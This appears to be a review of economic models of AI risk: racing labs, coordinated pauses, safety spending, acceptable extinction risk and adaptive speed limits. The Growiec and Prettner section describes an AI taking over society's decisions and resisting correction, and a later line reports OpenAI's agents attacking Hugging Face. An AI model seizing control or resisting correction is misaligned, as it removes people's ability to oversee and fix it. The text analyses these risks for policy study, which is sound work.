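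| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
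| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan chose c so that three racing companies would put half their compute into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be to produce that speed, but it doesn't show that the prize explains how fast companies go today. The slow speeds under a common rule are also extreme, partly because the model ignores revenue during takeoff. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

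Competition can also undo part of a gain in safety. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing companies would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent, and about a quarter of the safety gain would be lost.

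Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers safety controls and audits, but sets no limit on speed. If it led every company to devote 25 percent of compute to safety research, racing companies would raise capability research to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent. If the companies also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

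Restraint by one company achieves less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts capability research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, leaving a 57 percent chance of catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that rivals will slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to what each company would keep without winning, and by speeding up if the prize is small.

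In this model, publishing all capability research immediately would work as well as a common rule. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would advance every system, so each would take into account all the danger its research added. But real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

### Stopping together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both favoured a pause if every competitor would join. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why companies that want such a pause might still keep going. In their model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

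If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop at a limited level of technology. If detection is slow, a firm that stops first may fall behind for a long time before its rival reacts. Racing until disaster can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by stopping alone. Both firms also race to disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, even if both would have been willing to stop. Faster detection helps a firm prove that it has stopped, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first.

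*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a further problem with agreements between countries. In its scenario, two countries pause capability research while their stocks of compute keep doubling every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumes, it catches up faster the later it starts, so the leader has less time to notice and respond.

Suppose cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it undetected. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds, but loses 1.5 if the other country notices in time and an open race begins. A detection chance of about 32 percent (0.7/2.2) is therefore just enough to deter cheating. The less time the other country has to notice, the more monitoring it needs to reach that chance.

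| Months into the pause | Time the trailing country needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 3.2% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 5.6% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% |

At the costs Gan uses, monitoring at a rate above 5.6 percent a month costs more than either country gains from cooperating, so the agreement holds only until month 18.9. Halving the monitoring cost extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan is longer than either period. Freezing the number of chips as well would stop the catch-up time from shrinking, but inspectors would also have to monitor chip factories.

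The dates are illustrative, because Gan had no evidence for the main payoffs. How much a joint pause reduces danger also depends on what happens afterwards. In the model, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period, but 79 percent if the trailing country, whose safety research is half as productive, goes on to complete its own.

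### What companies actually devote to safety

Testing these models would require data on how companies divide their resources, and companies publish little of it. When OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give staff numbers to a columnist, the research firm Glass.ai estimated them from public profiles and other online sources. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 percent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low but offered no others, and xAI did not respond. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

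Publications are an even worse guide. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which counts companies' research posts, objected that companies don't publish most of their work on language-model capabilities.

The data on compute are a little better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and development and the other half to serve customers. This is close to Gan's assumption that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, but the estimate doesn't separate safety research from other research and development.

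In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received that much. The pledged amount was also fixed, so its share of OpenAI's compute would have shrunk as the company grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, so 20 percent of the 2023 stock would have been little more than 1 percent of the total by the end of 2025.

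Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* describes a similar decision in 2026, when OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave its responsibilities to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI's workweek data show that its total safety work grew that year, so the breakup of one team is weak evidence about overall effort. But it shows how easily a company can reverse an organisational commitment.

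Companies in the same race also behave differently from one another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral but not to the other companies it assessed. Gan's model cannot explain such differences, because its companies are identical and make identical choices. A model with unequal teams, like that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, could explain some of them.

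In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI unilaterally paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause. This fits Gan's prediction that rivals don't fully match one company's restraint, although two weeks gave them little time to respond.

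The 20 percent overhead may matter more than the pause because it continues. If it applied to all capability research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would be about 9 percent slower under Gan's assumption that the pace rises with the square root of compute. A rival that skipped the monitoring would avoid that slowdown every month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that pacing needs to be predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies, instead of depending on ad hoc decisions to slow down.

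## How much added risk is faster growth worth?

Faster AI research may be worth pursuing even where it raises total risk, because it also brings higher incomes and better medicine. How much risk those benefits could justify depends largely on how much people gain from getting richer when they are already fairly rich.

### The break-even gamble

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a single decision. If society uses advanced AI, everyone dies at once with probability P. Otherwise consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. Let U_0 be the value of the future without AI and U_AI its value if the gamble succeeds. Death counts as zero, so the gamble is worthwhile if (1−P)·U_AI exceeds U_0, and the largest acceptable risk is

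P* = 1 − U_0/U_AI

To find the two values, add up utility over all future years, discounted at a rate ρ. If consumption starts at C and grows at a rate g, this gives

γ = 1 (logarithmic utility): U = ln(C)/ρ + g/ρ²

γ = 2: U = 1/ρ − 1/( C·(ρ+g) )

Jones sets ρ at 2 percent a year, half of which reflects each person's own chance of dying. American estimates of the value of a year of life are about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption, so ln(C) is 6 in the first case and C is 7 in the second. The table uses these assumptions, and its welfare figures are comparable only within a column.

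| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare with 2% growth | 350 | 83.3 | 46.4 |
| Welfare with 10% growth | 550 | 92.9 | 48.8 |
| Welfare with infinite consumption at once | unlimited | 100 | 50 |
| Largest acceptable risk for 10% growth | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption | anything below 100% | 17% | 7.1% |

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so a large enough gain in income can justify almost any risk. When γ is above 1, the ceiling on utility prevents this. At γ = 2, people today already have six sevenths of the maximum utility that income can provide, and ordinary growth will gradually close the remaining gap, so AI only closes it sooner. At γ = 3, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 2.6 percent.

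Jones also considers danger that accrues for as long as society uses the AI. Each year of use then raises consumption by 10 percent but carries an expected loss worth 6δ years of consumption, where δ is the hazard rate, so using the AI is worthwhile only if δ is below about 1.7 percent. At 2 percent, society should stop at once, whatever γ is. At 1 percent, it should continue until rising incomes have made a year of life worth ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, reaching that point takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich and the cumulative chance of extinction is 33 percent. With γ = 2, it takes four and a half years, by which time people are 57 percent richer and the chance is 4 percent. Poorer people would accept more risk than richer ones because they gain more from extra consumption.

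The discount rate, ρ, cancels out of this second calculation because the danger and the higher income affect the whole future in the same proportion, but it matters in the one-off gamble. If γ is above 1, a lower ρ puts more weight on the future and so reduces the acceptable risk, which falls to zero as ρ does. People would then be risking an endless future for a gain that ordinary growth would eventually bring anyway.

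### Why longer lives change the answer

An extra year of life brings a full year's utility, however rich the person is. Suppose AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At γ = 2, this raises the value of a successful gamble from 48.8 to 65.4 and the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. At γ = 3, the acceptable risk rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent.

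When AI also lengthens lives, putting more weight on the future can raise the acceptable risk. Jones lowers the effective discount rate to 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, and finds that at γ = 2 an extinction risk of up to 91 percent becomes acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption and longer lives. The figure is so high partly because a discount rate near zero makes the future enormously valuable if AI succeeds. It also assumes that births continue at the same rate, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans doubles the population, and the acceptable risk is 50 percent.

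Both examples treat extinction as equivalent to the same number of separate deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and those people would accept less risk.

A more practical limitation is that the model makes society gamble now or never. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today, and ten years of safety research would halve it. At γ = 2, with the gain in lifespan, never using AI is worth 46.4, gambling today 52.3, and gambling after ten years 56.3. So even when the risk is below the break-even level, society may still do better to wait, as Jones also notes.

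### When growth requires an AI takeover

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner tie the benefit and the danger more closely together. They argue that human decisions would hold back an economy in which machines could do everything else, so truly explosive growth requires AI to take over the main decisions too. People then cannot correct a mistake. Extinction follows if the AI's goals are misaligned from the start, or if they start out aligned but go wrong later and the AI resists correction. The total probability is

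p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1−p3)·p4

where p1 is the chance that such AI arrives, p2 that it then takes over, p3 that it is misaligned, and p4 that an initially aligned AI can't be corrected. If all four are 50 percent, the total is 19 percent.

An AI could go wrong, for example, by pursuing something unrelated to people, by working from an idea of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as clean water, or by ignoring the side effects of growth as they accumulate. Society could also come to depend on an AI that later stops working.

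Growiec and Prettner compare growth of 1.75 percent a year without a takeover with 5 to 40 percent after one. In their main case, where γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and a takeover raises growth to 30 percent, a planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept a takeover only if people had at least 196 years left. If the hazard rate rose steadily as people got richer, the planner would never accept one.

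The acceptable risk of 0.28 percent is far below Jones's figures, mainly because the two papers value life differently. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calculation. Replacing 430 with six and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk to about 16 percent. Six is the better figure because it is based on what people give up to reduce their own risk of dying.

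The effect of patience also depends on γ. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1 percent raises the acceptable immediate risk from 45 to 69 percent with logarithmic utility, but lowers it from 0.28 to 0.22 percent at γ = 1.5. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so the advantage of fast growth keeps increasing and patient people want it more. At γ = 1.5, utility has a ceiling, so fast and slow growth eventually lead to nearly the same utility.

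If society can't stop AI, it still has to decide how much to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, even with logarithmic utility, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This result depends much less on the value of life, since Jones's figure still gives about 80 percent. But the calculation assumes consumption grows by 30 percent a year, so after a decade people would still be richer than they are now, even after giving up that share.

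### How much should society spend on safety?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a roughly 0.3 percent risk of death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

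Spending can rarely remove the whole risk, however. In the main case of the March 2025 draft, AI carries a 1 percent chance of extinction in ten years' time, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. If society spends x years' worth of GDP on safety in the meantime, the risk falls to

0.5% + 0.5% · (½)^x

The draft puts the best level of spending at 15.8 percent of GDP a year, and then varies one assumption at a time.

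| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| Future people count as much as one further generation | 29.5% |

Jones also drew the assumptions at random 10 million times, with the risk ranging from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the draws and zero in a third of them, mostly those in which the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

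These results seem too high by the draft's own standard. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations appear to include the cost of one year's spending but the effect of ten. If they included all ten years' cost, the best level of spending would fall to zero in the main case and, by a rough calculation, in about five sixths of the random draws.

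Even with the correction, there is still a case for spending at higher levels of risk. The 15.8 percent becomes the right amount to spend for a 10 percent risk, and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

Much also depends on how effectively the first dollars spent reduce risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley's estimate for their $400 billion programme implies that early spending is about twenty times as effective as in Jones's main case. At that rate, even if Americans alone paid for the programme, each would pay about $1,200 for a 0.1-point reduction in risk worth $10,000. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue for more spending without relying on future generations. Their argument holds for AI if the risk is several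 percent or if cheap ways of reducing it remain, but a 1 percent risk alone isn't enough to support it.

### Adopting slowly while the harms are unknown

A society can adopt AI in some sectors before others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. The possible harms include disinformation and cyberattacks, which cause economic losses but don't end civilisation.

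In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology by then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is harmful, to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best plan is to start with the sectors where harm would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. Adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year.

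If the technology raises growth to 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption is slower for a more capable technology because, in the model, it also does more damage. At a discount rate of 4 percent, damage growing by 3.8 percent a year loses only 0.2 percent of its present value each year. A permanent loss then weighs as much as 500 years of today's damage, compared with about 70 years at the lower growth rate.

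That result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6 percent, the same equations give full adoption sooner for the faster-growing technology, after about 24 years compared with 31 for the slower one. People who give future generations more weight should adopt more slowly. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which rules out explosive growth. It leaves out the falling value of extra consumption, which drives Jones's results.

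Firms that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing its use, or banning it from the most dangerous sectors until the estimated risk is low enough.

### Learning by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn whether the technology is harmful through the passage of time alone. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms appear only when people use it. A laboratory test may show that a chatbot answers correctly, but not how it affects students' motivation over several years. If people learn about harms through use, delaying adoption also delays that learning.

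Suppose that using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 1, but also does damage of 4 if AI is harmful. If society can't learn from using AI whether it is harmful, it should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. Now suppose there are two periods, and full use in the first shows for certain whether AI is harmful, in which case society abandons it before the second. At a 35 percent probability of harm, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.4, but the second brings an expected gain of 0.65. Adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of 40 percent if society doesn't discount the second period. Heavy discounting moves this limit back towards 25 percent, so in this example a more patient society has more reason to adopt AI quickly.

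If society can't reverse adoption, a partial trial is better. With the same numbers, if the chance of detecting harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI, someone who puts the probability of harm at 20 percent should start by using AI in two thirds of the economy instead of all of it, and someone who puts it at 28 percent should start with about 43 percent instead of none.

Gans's argument works well for harms that people can survive and correct. It doesn't support risking extinction, since nobody would be left to use the lesson. For the most dangerous systems, people have to learn from safer experiments or from weaker systems that fail in similar ways.

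### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a technology may advance per unit of time that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. For AI, this would be a cap on dF/dt, the pace of capability growth. The regulator doesn't need to know how much risk a company likes to take or how it learns, including whether it learns more by waiting or by building. The adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later without having promised to.

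A careful company can use the time to study each system before building the next, while a reckless one cannot exceed the cap. Either way, society can still stop if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), reaches a similar result for a limit on the amount of a technology in use, and shows that without such rules the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

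A rule with the best worst-case outcome may do worse on average than one based on a good guess about how companies learn. It also protects people only if the regulator learns of bad results in time and acts on them, which is hard if the company has the evidence and wants to continue.

The more patient people are, the lower the limit should be, because waiting hurts only those who want the benefits soon. Counting future generations would presumably lower it further, since they would share an irreversible loss. *Technology Speed Limits* nevertheless judges that the 2023 public call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had since caused no significant harm and had taught researchers a great deal. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.
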